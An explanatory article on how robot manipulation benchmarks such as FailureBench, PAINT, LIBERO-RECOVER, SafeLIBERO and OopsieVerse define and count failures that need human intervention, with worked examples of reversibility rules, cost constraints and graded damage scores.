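# Measuring failures that need human intervention in robot manipulation benchmarks

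## Robots that learn by trial and the failures that need a person

Robot manipulation is the part of robotics concerned with handling objects, for example by grasping, pushing, inserting or pouring. Many such robots now learn at least part of their skill by trial and error, and some errors leave a scene that the robot cannot put right, such as when a cup rolls off the table or a glass breaks. These are intervention-requiring failures, meaning that a person must act before useful work or learning can continue. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) built FailureBench, a simulated benchmark for such failures. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring rules, so that different groups can compare their methods. Understanding FailureBench's scores requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with trial and error, and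 one small task is enough to introduce most of it.

### A puck, a table and an arm

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) presents 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm. In one, the arm pushes a puck across a table to a target. FailureBench includes a version of this task with a boundary around the workspace.

The simulation advances in discrete time steps. At each step the robot receives the state, a description of the current situation. In Meta-World this is a list of 39 numbers: the gripper's position and how far it is open, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same readings from the previous step, and the target's position. The robot then takes an action, given by four numbers, three for the movement of the gripper and one for its fingers. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. For each state, it usually gives a probability distribution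 over actions, from which the robot draws one.

After each action the simulator computes a reward, which in Meta-World runs from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning the task is solved. An episode is one attempt at the task, and its return is the sum of its rewards. In a 100-step episode, the return cannot exceed 1,000. A policy that has the puck on the target after 40 steps and keeps it there collects 600 over the remaining 60, plus any partial credit it earned earlier. Return therefore depends on speed as well as success. Yu and colleagues warn that reward values do not directly indicate how successful a policy is, and they score success separately, typically by whether the object is within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 cm.

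Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2020), in *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*, give the standard formal version, the Markov decision process. It is a tuple $(S, A, R, T, \gamma)$ of possible states $S$, possible actions $A$, a reward function $R$, the probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward $i$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^i$, so later rewards count for less. Learning algorithms commonly maximise this discounted sum, while benchmark tables tend to report the undiscounted sum.

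A reset puts the arm and the puck back in a starting state between episodes. A person, a machine or the simulator can perform it. A seed is one independent training run, started from its own random numbers. Chance enters learning at many points, such as where the puck starts and which actions the robot draws, so the same method can produce quite different policies. Researchers therefore repeat the training. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), a revision of the original suite, reports results over 10 seeds, while Li and colleagues average the returns over three seeds in their comparison of safe-learning methods.

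### Copying first, practising afterwards

The most direct way to teach a robot is by imitation. In behaviour cloning, a person steers the arm through the task, a computer records the states and actions, and a training program adjusts the policy until it reproduces them. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant approach in manipulation, including for vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The paper adds that even a slight change in lighting or layout can make such a model fail.

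A robot that learns by copying demonstrations can fail when it starts from a position they didn't include. In a small experiment, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, used demonstrations to train a self-built arm to put a cube in a tray. Run on its own, the policy succeeded the first time. In an unattended loop, it failed all five attempts because each began wherever the arm had stopped, while every demonstration had begun from the same home pose. Returning the arm to that pose between attempts fixed the problem.

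Reinforcement learning does not need a demonstration for every new situation. The robot tries actions, and the algorithm makes those that led to higher returns more likely. This takes a very large number of trials. Offline-to-online training first trains the policy offline on recorded data, without moving the robot, and then improves it online through the robot's own new attempts. For each FailureBench task, Li and colleagues start from 20 recorded trajectories of medium quality. They train a policy by behaviour cloning, improve it offline with reinforcement learning, and then fine-tune it for a million steps in the simulator. On a real arm, their online phase lasts 50 episodes.

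Both reinforcement-learning phases maximise the expected value of

$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

Here $A$, the advantage, is how much better an action does than the policy's average from that state, and $r$ is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. A good action has positive $A$, so raising its probability raises the score, but the clip removes any further gain once $r$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$. The policy therefore tends to change gradually, which helps it keep what it learned from the demonstrations, though the arm can still sample a bad action during training.

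To find a better push than the demonstrated one, the robot has to explore by trying pushes that nobody demonstrated. An odd push wastes a little time in the middle of the table, but near the edge it can send the puck to the floor. Li and colleagues attribute intervention-requiring failures to the randomness of exploration. Even rare failures add up over a long training run. If one step in 10,000 knocks the puck off, it will happen about 100 times in a million steps.

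Exploration is probably not the only cause, though. Telrandhe and Sharma froze their policies, so the arm was not learning during the sessions they analysed, yet a person still had to move cubes that it had knocked out of reach. A robot can therefore keep producing the same kind of failure when it is put to work after training.

### Putting a limit on unwanted events

One response is to subtract points from the reward whenever the puck falls. Someone then has to decide how large the penalty should be, and a policy can still lose the puck if it earns enough reward elsewhere to make up for it. Telrandhe and Sharma explicitly accept this kind of trade-off in their proposed scheduler, which takes the value of an attempt and subtracts weighted penalties for robot time, joint movement and each call for help.

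The constrained Markov decision process keeps a second account instead. Alongside the reward it has a cost, which marks unwanted events, and the aim is to maximise expected return while expected cost stays at or below a limit. In Li and colleagues' version the cost $C(s,a)$ is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. They look only a short way ahead, $H$ steps from the current step $t$, and require

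$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+H} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\; P\big(C(s_i,a_i)=1\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{safe}},$$

where $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ discounts later risks and $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$ is the limit. Say the puck is close to the edge, and the chance that it is over the edge is 1% at this step, 2% at the next and 4% at the one after. Without discounting, the sum is 0.07. A limit of 0.05 rules the behaviour out, while a limit of 0.1 lets it pass.

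The example shows that a limit above zero allows some failures, because the constraint applies to an average over possible futures. Li and colleagues call the sum a discounted probability, but it is an expected number of bad steps. If the cost stays at 1 while a puck lies on the floor for 50 steps, those steps can add 50 to an undiscounted sum over the episode, although somebody has to pick the puck up only once.

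### Failing the task, causing harm and needing a person

The mathematics works for any cost, so it does not determine which events the cost should mark. In ordinary use, "failure" covers several kinds of event, and some of the technical literature also groups them together. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, define safety to cover physical harm, damage to objects, broken constraints and task states from which the robot cannot recover. That definition suits a broad survey, but someone who has to count events needs to separate these kinds, because each can occur without the others.

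| Event | Task failed | Harm done | Person needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The puck stops 10 cm short of the target | yes | no | no |
| The puck reaches the target, but the gripper gouges the table on the way | no | yes | no |
| The robot closes a door that it has not learned to open | no | no | yes |
| The puck slides off the table, undamaged | yes | no | yes |
| The robot knocks a glass to the floor and it breaks | yes | yes | yes |

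Plain task failures are common and often easy to recover from. *Pretrained Visual Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a typical case from the simulated push task, in which the puck tips onto its side and rolls away. The episode fails even if the puck touched the target zone earlier. If the puck is still within reach, the robot can try again. On Telrandhe and Sharma's arm, six of the ten retries after a failed placement succeeded with no human reset in between.

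Harm is easier to miss when the robot completes the task, because a benchmark that checks only the goal gives safe and unsafe runs the same score. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) built 32 simulated household tasks in which a robot can reach the goal by an unsafe shortcut or a harmless route.

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for robots that practise with few resets. It gives the example of a robot learning to close a door. Once the robot succeeds, it can't practise again until the door is open, so either it learns to open the door or a person does it. The person's help is a routine reset after a success, so it should be counted as human labour but not as a failure.

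The last two rows are failures that require intervention in the strict sense. Sharma and colleagues use an object pushed out of the arm's reach to illustrate an irreversible state, which the robot cannot undo by any sequence of its own actions. Whether a state is irreversible depends on the robot as well as the scene. A robot with a longer arm might be able to retrieve the puck from beyond the edge, but it still could not repair the glass.

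### What a free reset hides

Simulation requires none of this labour. When the puck falls, the episode ends and the program puts everything back. Balaji and colleagues call the safety of simulation "largely artificial" because most simulators do not measure the damage that the same actions would do in reality.

The human labour can be estimated roughly, assuming that nothing breaks. Sharma and colleagues put the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, so a million steps of training contain 1,000 to 10,000 resets. On Telrandhe and Sharma's arm, a person took 8.8 seconds to perform a reset that the robot requested. At that rate, the resets alone would take about 2.5 to 24 hours of work. Li and colleagues' real arm ran at about five steps per second, so a million steps would take about 56 hours, and someone would have to be available throughout.

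Yu and colleagues recognized that their benchmark doesn't account for the manual effort of resetting, which they described as a challenge for real robots. They suggested making resets much rarer in the simulation but left that for later work.

Free resets also make learning look more effective than it would be without them. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, on simulated pick-and-place tasks of 80 steps each and varied how often they reset the scene. OpenVLA's success rate was 65% with a reset before every task, 37% with one every four tasks, and 0% with one every 32. SpatialVLA's fell from 65% to 25% to 2% over the same intervals. The models did worse partly because the arm, like Telrandhe and Sharma's, began each task from an unfamiliar pose. The objects also drifted apart and eventually out of reach, leaving the robot no reward to learn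 from.

Wu and colleagues also isolated the effect of those stranded objects by adding a script that reset the scene whenever an object had fallen off the table or lay beyond the arm's reach. On a real table, a person would have to do each of these resets. With the script, SpatialVLA's success rate at the longest interval rose from 14% to 64%. (The baseline is 14% here because the arm now returned to a standard pose between tasks.) The script also did better when every method had the same budget of 1,000 resets, so more frequent resets don't explain all of its advantage.

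### Four things to specify

A benchmark for these failures has to record what the free reset leaves out. It needs a failure rule, which is a test for whether a failure has occurred, based on states and actions. In the puck example, the rule can simply compare the puck's position with a boundary. The benchmark also needs a failure count with a stated unit and an interaction budget, which is the number of steps or episodes over which failures are counted. The unit matters because a puck that lies on the floor for 50 steps could count as one failure episode or 50 failure steps.

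Human help should be measured separately from failures, because people also step in when nothing has failed and because some interventions take much longer than others. One repair in Telrandhe and Sharma's sessions took 130 seconds, about fifteen times as long as a requested reset, but each counts as one intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a study on real robots, instead counts the steps during which a human controls the arm.

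The fourth measurement is task performance, which is needed because an arm that never moves will never lose the puck but won't complete the task either. It can be a success rate or a return, and the benchmark has to specify when to measure it. Failures and human help accumulate during training, whereas researchers often measure performance afterwards in separate trials. The success rates in *UniIntervene++*, for example, come from three evaluation runs of 20 episodes per task after training.

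## Failure as a yes-or-no rule

A failure rule decides whether a single moment of a robot's operation counts as a failure, yes or no. Benchmark designers have two main ways to write one. A structural definition counts a state as a failure if none of the robot's possible actions lead back to where it started. Alternatively, the designer can list particular events, such as a puck crossing a line, and have a program check for them at every step. Both methods can count a puck on the floor or a broken glass as a failure, but they often give different results for smaller accidents, such as a light touch on a vase.

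### Whether the robot can get back

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) define "stuck" structurally in *When to Ask for Help*. Their algorithm, PAINT, lets a robot practise unsupervised and call a person when it is stuck, so the definition must be exact.

Xie and colleagues treat one state as reachable from another if some policy has a non-zero probability of getting there. In a strongly connected Markov decision process, every state is reachable from every other. They point out that earlier research on practising with few resets generally assumed this kind of reversibility, which does not hold if a puck falls on the floor and the robot cannot retrieve it.

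Without the assumption, the states fall into connected components, groups within which the robot can get from any state to any other. Xie and colleagues define

$$\mathcal{R}_{\rho}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in the same component as the initial states,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of initial states. A state is reversible if $\mathcal{R}_{\rho}(s)=1$ and irreversible if $\mathcal{R}_{\rho}(s)=0$.

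The definition counts many states as reversible because it requires only "some policy", which need not be one the robot has learned. A robot that has shut a door it can't yet open is therefore still in a reversible state. Any non-zero probability of success is also enough, with no time limit, so a puck's position is reversible even if random movements would bring it back only once in a million attempts. Applying the definition to a physical robot would require adding a minimum probability and a time limit.

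Xie and colleagues also assume that the best policy never leaves the initial component, since otherwise somebody would have to reset the scene after every success. The assumption suits pushing a puck, which the arm can push back, but not cracking an egg into a bowl. Success there is irreversible, so the definition doesn't distinguish a successful crack from dropping the egg on the floor.

### One split per trajectory

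It follows from the definition that after an irreversible state, every later state is also irreversible until someone resets the scene. Take a trajectory $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$ that begins in an initial state, and suppose that $s_i$ is irreversible but a later state $s_j$ is reversible.

1. The robot went from $s_i$ to $s_j$, so $s_j$ is reachable from $s_i$.
2. Since $s_j$ is reversible, the initial states are reachable from $s_j$, and therefore from $s_i$ too.
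3. The trajectory ran from an initial state to $s_i$, so $s_i$ is reachable from the initial states.

Steps 2 and 3 put $s_i$ in the same component as the initial states, which makes it reversible and contradicts the starting assumption. Every trajectory therefore consists of reversible states $s_0, \ldots, s_k$ followed by irreversible states $s_{k+1}, \ldots, s_T$, although the irreversible part may be empty. This means a robot can fail at most once between resets, however long the puck then lies on the floor.

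The split also lets a person label every state in a trajectory as reversible or irreversible by checking only a few of them. The person can start with the middle state. If it is reversible, the split comes later, and if not, it comes earlier. Each check halves the number of states left to search, so a trajectory of 1,000 states takes about 10 checks. In a simulated maze with trenches that the robot could enter but not leave, PAINT needed 3,260 labels on average to cover 200,000 states, or about eight for each 500-step episode.

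PAINT uses the permanence in training as well. The algorithm replaces the reward in every irreversible state with $R_{\min}-\epsilon$, a little below the worst ordinary reward. As the robot can never leave, the discounted total is simply

$$\frac{R_{\min}-\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $R_{\min}=0$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, for example, falling into a trench is worth −10.

A wrong answer does more damage here than in step-by-step labelling because it can mislabel a long stretch at once. Xie and colleagues tested this in the maze by making 20% of the answers wrong in certain regions. To reduce the effect of these errors, they also asked about neighbouring states and took the majority answer. With ten states per question, the robot reached the goal 60% of the time when the errors labelled trench states as reversible, and 80% of the time when they labelled safe states near a trench as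 irreversible. Smaller groups gave lower success rates.

A person or program still has to decide each yes-or-no answer. Xie and colleagues wrote these decisions into their simulated tasks. In a tabletop task, the arm can no longer grasp a mug that it has dropped beyond a red boundary. In a peg-insertion task, they narrowed the table and removed its raised edges so that the peg could fall off. They also label the half-cheetah, a simulated running figure, irreversible when it has tipped by more than 120 degrees ($2\pi/3$ radians). The simulator makes the mug's label true by preventing the grasp, but the cheetah's label depends only on the angle, so a cheetah that learned to roll back onto its feet would still count as stuck. In practice, then, the program also applies the structural definition through thresholds that a designer chose.

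### FailureBench's list of events

In Li and colleagues' FailureBench, each task has one event that sets the cost $C(s,a)$ to 1. All four tasks are modified Meta-World tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm.

| Task | What the robot has to do | Event that sets the cost to 1 | Real accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | Push a puck to a target | The puck crosses the workspace boundary | An object falls to the floor or ends up out of reach |
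| Bounded Soccer | Hit a ball into a goal | The ball crosses the boundary | A ball rolls away |
| Fragile Push Wall | Push a fragile object to a target behind a wall | The object hits the wall | The object breaks and someone has to replace it |
| Obstructed Push | Push an object to a target past a fragile vase | Something hits the vase | The vase breaks |

A program needs more detail than this list gives. Neither the paper nor the project page gives the coordinates of the boundaries or the exact test for a collision. Li and colleagues' demonstration videos display the distance from the object to the wall and the smallest distance from the arm to the vase. The simulator may therefore check distances instead of contacts, in which case even a one-centimetre threshold would count near misses. The paper counts any collision with the vase, but if the simulator checks only the arm, it would miss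 cases where the pushed object hits the vase and the arm does not.

The paper and project page don't state whether a failure ends the episode, either. The results are weak evidence that it does. In Fragile Push Wall, Li and colleagues report an average of 3,393 failure episodes in a million training steps, so the average training episode had fewer than 295 steps. Their tuned policy earned an average return of 3,220, which would take at least 322 steps at Meta-World's maximum reward of 10 per step. Training episodes therefore seem to have been shorter than the episodes used to measure return, which would happen if collisions ended them early. However, some other methods have negative average returns on this task. Meta-World's reward is never negative, so FailureBench must use a different one, and its maximum may not be 10.

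Even if every threshold were published, the counted events would still be proxies for accidents. Li and colleagues repeat the wall task on the real arm with an object they assume is fragile, and count it as damaged if it touches the wall, whether or not it is. This is a sensible way to avoid breaking things, but it counts wall contacts, and the number of times a person had to replace something could be much lower.

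The choice of events also shapes what the robot learns. Li and colleagues train a network to predict $C$ and let a separate policy take over when the predicted risk is too high, so the same rule defines both the training target and the score. If that rule counts a harmless touch as a failure, the robot will learn to avoid harmless touches and score better for it, even if avoiding them saves no human work.

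### Where the two rules disagree

A few borderline cases show how far each rule is from the question of whether a person has to act.

| Case | Structural definition | FailureBench's kind of list | Must a person act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The puck is just over the line but within the arm's reach | reversible | failure | no |
| The arm brushes a vase, which stays upright and intact | reversible | failure | no |
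| Some water spills, but the robot can carry on | irreversible if the state includes the water | no failure unless the list includes spills | not for the task to continue |
| The puck falls to the floor beside a mobile robot that can pick it up | reversible | failure | no |
| The robot shuts a door that it hasn't learned to open | reversible | no failure unless the list includes it | yes |

If the designer draws the boundary inside the arm's reach, the benchmark records a failure for a puck just over the line even when the robot could bring it back. If the boundary lies beyond the arm's reach, a puck can be stranded without the benchmark recording a failure. Recorded failures match the cases that need human intervention only if the boundary follows the arm's reach exactly, and that reach is rarely a neat rectangle.

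A single split doesn't work in this case either, because the cost returns to 0 when the arm drags the puck back over the line, and it may go to 1 again later. A touch on the vase may last for only one step. A labeller therefore can't use PAINT's halving method with such a list, and somebody or something has to check every step. If the arm weren't touching the vase at the midpoint, the method would mark every earlier step as safe, including the one in which the arm hit it.

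The touch on the vase is hard to classify because contact alone doesn't determine the damage. A real vase might survive a gentle brush and break under a hard knock. A designer could add a minimum force to the rule so that the gentlest touches don't count as failures, but the rule would still treat a slight chip and a shattered vase alike. OopsieVerse instead measures the degree of damage.

Whether the spill is irreversible under Xie and colleagues' definition depends largely on what the designer includes in the state. If the state includes the water, the spill is irreversible because the robot can't return water to a cup, even if the puck task can go on. Meta-World's 39 numbers cover positions and orientations but no liquids, so if they are the whole state, the spill doesn't change it. A very detailed state would make almost nothing reversible, since the gripper wears slightly with each grasp.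 Choosing what belongs in the state is much like writing a list of events, although the choice is less visible.

Suppose engineers give a robot new actions, such as driving around the table, and take none away. Every route it had before still exists, so no reversible state becomes irreversible. Some irreversible states become reversible, including the one with the puck on the floor. But new abilities also allow new accidents, such as driving down the stairs, so a more capable robot could have fewer structural failures or more.

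A designer's list applies the same rule to both robots. This makes their counts easier to compare, but it also records a failure for the mobile robot when it could have fetched the puck. The boundary stays fixed once drawn, but it is not entirely neutral, because the designer usually has a particular arm in mind when drawing it.

Whether the robot can open the door depends on what it has learned. Yet two methods that train the same arm face the same set of irreversible states, however good their policies are. This helps when comparing methods, but a person looking after the less skilled robot will have to open more doors.

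Even when both rules detect a failure, they may detect it at different times. If the robot in Bounded Soccer kicks the ball so hard that no policy could get it back, the state is irreversible from the moment of the kick. The cost stays at 0 until the ball crosses the boundary, perhaps many steps later, and then becomes 1. Because the kick caused the failure, a method that intervenes when the ball nears the line will be too late.

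A learned version of either rule introduces further errors. PAINT has to estimate reversibility during training, so Xie and colleagues train a classifier on the labelled states. In the maze, it correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible but marked everything else as irreversible, including places the robot could have left. They see this as an advantage because it kept the robot from exploring areas irrelevant to the task. But the classifier would be a poor way to count failures, because it would count every visit to those areas as one.

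### Failures that a better policy could undo

Many manipulation failures are reversible, and a robot that recovers from them by itself doesn't need a person to intervene. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *LIBERO-RECOVER* entirely from reversible failures in LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks with written instructions. They ran six models on 130 of the tasks and saved the states in which an attempt had gone wrong, without staging any failures. Each of the 2,178 resulting scenarios starts from one of these states.

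Their definition starts with two conditions. Let $\mathcal{G}(s,l)$ be 1 when state $s$ meets the goal of instruction $l$. A state $s_f$ is a recoverable failure if

$$\mathcal{G}(s_f,l)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{some policy } \pi_{\text{rec}} \text{ leads from } s_f \text{ to a state } s_T \text{ with } \mathcal{G}(s_T,l)=1.$$

On their own, these conditions would count every unfinished task as a failure, such as a bowl that is halfway to its plate. Liu and colleagues therefore add that the robot's own action must have caused the change and that continuing as before would no longer complete the task. The last condition depends on the policy in use. If a bottle falls over, one policy may adjust its grip while another keeps reaching for where the neck used to be, so the fallen bottle is a failure only for the second policy.

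Liu and colleagues sort the scenarios into four levels. At level 1, the robot has missed its grasp but nothing has moved, so it can try again. Level 2 requires a different action, such as a new grip on a moka pot that has tipped onto its side. At level 3, the robot must first put an object back into a usable position. At level 4, it must first clear an obstacle, such as a bowl that blocks the path to a wine bottle.

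The models did far worse from these states than from ordinary starting positions. OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, succeeded in 94.5% to 98.4% of attempts on the four standard task groups, but in only 15.6% to 32.6% of attempts from the failure states. On LIBERO-Goal tasks, its recovery rate fell with severity, from 56.9% at level 1 to 30.8% at level 2, 8.9% at level 3 and 3.9% at level 4. In the largest group, LIBERO-100, all six models scored 0% at level 4.

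None of those level 4 states is irreversible under the benchmark's definition, but with these six models, a person would have had to step in every time. The gap between what some policy could do and what the installed policy does is therefore large, and counting only irreversible states would miss the human work this gap causes.

Liu and colleagues saved the simulator's state every 20 steps during a failed attempt by GR00T, another of the models, and restarted GR00T from each saved state. It completed the task from the two states before the mishap and from none of the later ones. This pattern resembles PAINT's single split, but it has not been proved. A policy may recover by luck on one run and fail on the next, and further training can move the point at which it gets stuck. When Liu and colleagues added human demonstrations of recovery to the training data of one GR00T version, its average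 success from failure states rose from 17.8% to 21.2%. A failure rule that depended on the current policy would therefore change as the robot learned, making it awkward for counting failures over a training run.

Showing that some policy can recover is difficult. Liu and colleagues used a model that interprets video to propose the level of each failure and the action needed to correct it. Four people with experience of operating robots remotely then checked whether the correction was physically possible and sufficient. These operators also demonstrated recoveries in 413 scenarios, but Liu and colleagues used those scenarios for training, not testing, so the evidence that the test scenarios are recoverable is the operators' judgement. The tests also shift loose objects by up to 2 cm and start half of the runs with the gripper closed, so the robot doesn't begin in exactly the state that the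 operators assessed.

The time limit matters too. Liu and colleagues allow 520 steps, or 26 seconds at 20 steps per second, so a robot that would have recovered in 30 seconds counts as a failure. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), a study of recovery on the same tasks, found that the default limits in a common software library are barely longer than the longest demonstration in each group of tasks. The group with the longest tasks has as few as 15 spare steps, which at 20 steps per second gives a robot working at the pace of the slowest demonstration less than a second to correct a mistake. The study therefore doubled the limits. The original limit for the longest tasks was also 520 steps, although attempts in *LIBERO-RECOVER* begin partway through a task and may have less left to do.

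### Collision rules for vision-language-action models

In several recent safety benchmarks, the designer's list of failures contains little more than collisions. *VLSA* (2025) introduced SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to LIBERO tasks, either close to the target object or in the robot's path. The paper reports a collision avoidance rate alongside the success rate. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, defines the collision avoidance rate as the percentage of episodes without a collision. An episode in which the arm grazes one obstacle therefore counts the same as one in which it knocks every obstacle off the table.

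Papers that use SafeLIBERO don't all test for collisions in the same way. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) counts an episode as a collision if there is contact with any obstacle other than the target. *VLPSA* (2026) describes an expanded test that scans all contacts in the simulation and separates overlaps between visible shapes from artefacts of the simpler shapes that the physics engine uses. A bump from the robot's elbow, or a contact between two surfaces that never visibly touch, could count under one test and not under another, so two SafeLIBERO collision rates may differ even if the robots behaved identically. The tasks vary as well, because *Your Model Already Knows* adds a level with moving obstacles.

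A collision with an obstacle does not always require human help, because the obstacle may wobble and stay upright or fall over somewhere harmless. A rule limited to obstacles also misses accidents with the target object. If the robot drops and breaks the cup it was supposed to deliver, it has failed the task, but the episode can still be free of collisions.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) has a longer list, with eight kinds of constraint covering contact between the robot, the objects and the rest of the scene, as well as strain on the robot itself. One rule is broken when the torque in a joint exceeds 87 newton-metres, and another when the arm hits itself. The benchmark specifies which rules apply to each task, since a robot can't be banned from touching an object it has to push. An increase in torque from 86.9 to 87.1 newton-metres is enough to create a violation, so the paper tests how sensitive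 its results are to the choice of thresholds.

Adding more thresholds does not make simulated contact more like real contact. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for physical and semantic safety, acknowledges that a simulation cannot fully capture how objects behave when they touch. This is a serious limitation for a rule about fragile objects, because the verdict depends entirely on the contact.

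*SafeVLA-Bench* offers a practical way to deal with disagreements about rules. It runs each model under the original benchmark's procedure, records what happens and applies the safety rules afterwards, so researchers who prefer a different threshold can score the same recordings again. With recorded puck positions, they could recount the failures in Bounded Push using the actual limit of the arm's reach as the boundary, but only if the episodes had continued after the puck crossed the original boundary.

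## Damage by degree and success without damage

OopsieVerse, which Balaji and colleagues presented at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, grades damage on a scale instead of by a yes-or-no rule. Its DamageSim plugin calculates damage while a simulation runs, and OopsieBench is a set of 32 household tasks for testing robots with the plugin. The tasks come from 21 designs, some of which exist in both of the benchmark's simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa.

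### From contact forces to health

DamageSim gives the robot and every tracked object a health value, which starts at 100 and can fall to 0. An object may consist of several rigid parts, such as a cabinet's frame and its drawer. Each part has its own health, and the object's health is that of its worst part. At every step $t$, DamageSim subtracts the new damage:

$$h(t) = h(t-1) - \big(d_{\text{mech}}(t) + d_{\text{therm}}(t) + d_{\text{fluid}}(t)\big).$$

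The mechanical term starts from the contact forces on a part and the part's acceleration, both of which the simulator already calculates. DamageSim splits each force into components parallel and perpendicular to the acceleration, then sums the magnitudes of each to get $F_{\parallel}$ and $F_{\perp}$. When a falling cup hits the floor, $F_{\parallel}$ is large because the force points in the direction of the cup's acceleration. When something squeezes an object without moving it much, $F_{\perp}$ is large. Because DamageSim sums magnitudes, the forces from two fingers pressing on opposite sides of an egg add up instead of cancelling out, which is sensible because squeezing can crack the egg without moving it.

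A weighted sum gives the load, and only the load above a threshold does damage:

$$\varepsilon = \alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp}, \qquad d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda \max(\varepsilon - \mathcal{E},\, 0).$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how sensitive the object is to impacts and to squeezing. A paper cup, for example, survives a fall but crumples in a tight grip, so its $\beta$ should be larger than its $\alpha$. The object loses $\Lambda$ health points for each unit of load above the threshold $\mathcal{E}$.

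Picking up an egg is one of the benchmark's tasks, but the paper's table of mechanical settings includes neither an egg nor a pan, so the values here are invented. Suppose the egg has $\alpha=\beta=1$, a threshold of 10 newtons and $\Lambda=5$, and the pan has $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.5$, a threshold of 150 newtons and $\Lambda=0.1$.

| Event | $F_{\parallel}$ | $F_{\perp}$ | Load | Load above threshold | Health lost in one step |
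|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fingers hold the egg with 4 N each | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Two fingers hold the egg with 6 N each | 0 | 12 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Two fingers hold the pan with 6 N each | 0 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| The egg lands on the counter | 40 | 0 | 40 | 30 | all 100 (the formula gives 150) |
| The pan lands on the counter | 190 | 0 | 190 | 40 | 4 |

The firmer grip takes ten steps to destroy the egg, so the robot has time to loosen its fingers. But the formula counts steps, not seconds, which matters for a benchmark that runs in two simulators. If a simulator's steps were half as long, the same steady squeeze would do twice the damage per second unless someone also halved $\Lambda$.

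The settings make the scale less gradual than the formula suggests. Balaji and colleagues set $\Lambda$ to 100 for eight of the 18 objects in their table, including the wineglass, the wine bottle and the laptop. The wineglass has a threshold of 15, so a load of 16 in a single step takes it from perfect health to zero. Health is almost all-or-nothing for objects like this. Intermediate values are more common for sturdier things such as the coffee cup ($\Lambda=1$) and the robot ($\Lambda=0.2$). Other settings practically exempt an object from damage. The scrubbing brush has weights of 0.01 and a threshold of 300, so it loses health only when the forces on it exceed 30,000 newtons, roughly the weight of three tonnes.

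### Heat and water

The other two terms work the same way. An object outside its safe temperature range loses health at every step in proportion to how many degrees outside the range it is. The robot loses one point per step for each degree above 40. At 60 degrees, its health would reach zero after five steps, a fraction of a second at typical simulation rates, which seems harsh for a metal arm. A wet object loses health in proportion to the number of liquid particles touching it beyond a tolerated amount. The laptop loses five points per step for each particle beyond 20.

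Only the OmniGibson version includes damage from heat and water, because only that simulator provides the necessary readings. UT Austin's *OopsieBench* page lists both mechanical and fluid damage as hazards of turning on a faucet in OmniGibson. In RoboCasa's faucet task, DamageSim can register only mechanical damage. A robot that soaks its gripper could therefore fail the safety test in OmniGibson but pass it in RoboCasa.

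### Two scores, with two limits

Task completion is the percentage of test attempts, or rollouts, in which the robot reaches the goal. Safe completion is the percentage in which it does so without exceeding a damage limit. The difference is the percentage of attempts that an ordinary benchmark would count as successes even though the robot damaged something.

Balaji and colleagues use two limits for safety. In their experiments with imitation learning, they count a rollout as safe if every object's health stays above 95. In their tests of GR00T, the vision-language-action model, they count it as safe only if there is no damage event. The pan in the example lands with a health of 96, so dropping it is safe under the first limit but not the second.

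The choice of damage limit can change a score considerably. Imagine 30 rollouts that all reach the goal. In 10 of them no object loses health, in 12 the worst-hit object loses between one and four points, and in 8 some object loses more than five. For these same rollouts, safe completion is 73% with the looser limit and 33% with the stricter one. The stricter limit can never give the higher score, so it would put GR00T at a disadvantage in a comparison with the imitation policies.

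### Cleaner demonstrations

For the imitation experiments, operators steered a simulated robot through five tasks: shelving a cereal box, lifting an egg, adding wood to a fire, pouring water near a laptop and wiping a countertop. In half of the demonstrations, they saw a live health bar for each object. The bars also showed damage outside the camera's view, such as when a wine bottle fell behind the furniture.

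Balaji and colleagues then trained a separate policy on each of five selections of this data. The first included all the demonstrations, the second only those recorded with health bars, and the third only those recorded without them. The fourth excluded every episode in which an object's health fell below 95. The fifth kept those episodes but cut individual steps that led to too much damage within the next eight steps. They tested each policy on 30 rollouts per task, varying the positions and sizes of the objects.

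On the countertop task, the policy trained on all the data completed 100% of its rollouts but only 35% safely. With only 30 rollouts, the true rate of safe completion could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 53%. Even 53% is far below the observed completion rate.

In this task, the robot damages itself by pressing too hard on the counter. With the robot's published settings, pressing with 71 newtons for 25 steps is enough to lower its health to 95 and make the rollout unsafe. Nobody would have to repair anything after one such wipe, although months of them might wear out a joint.

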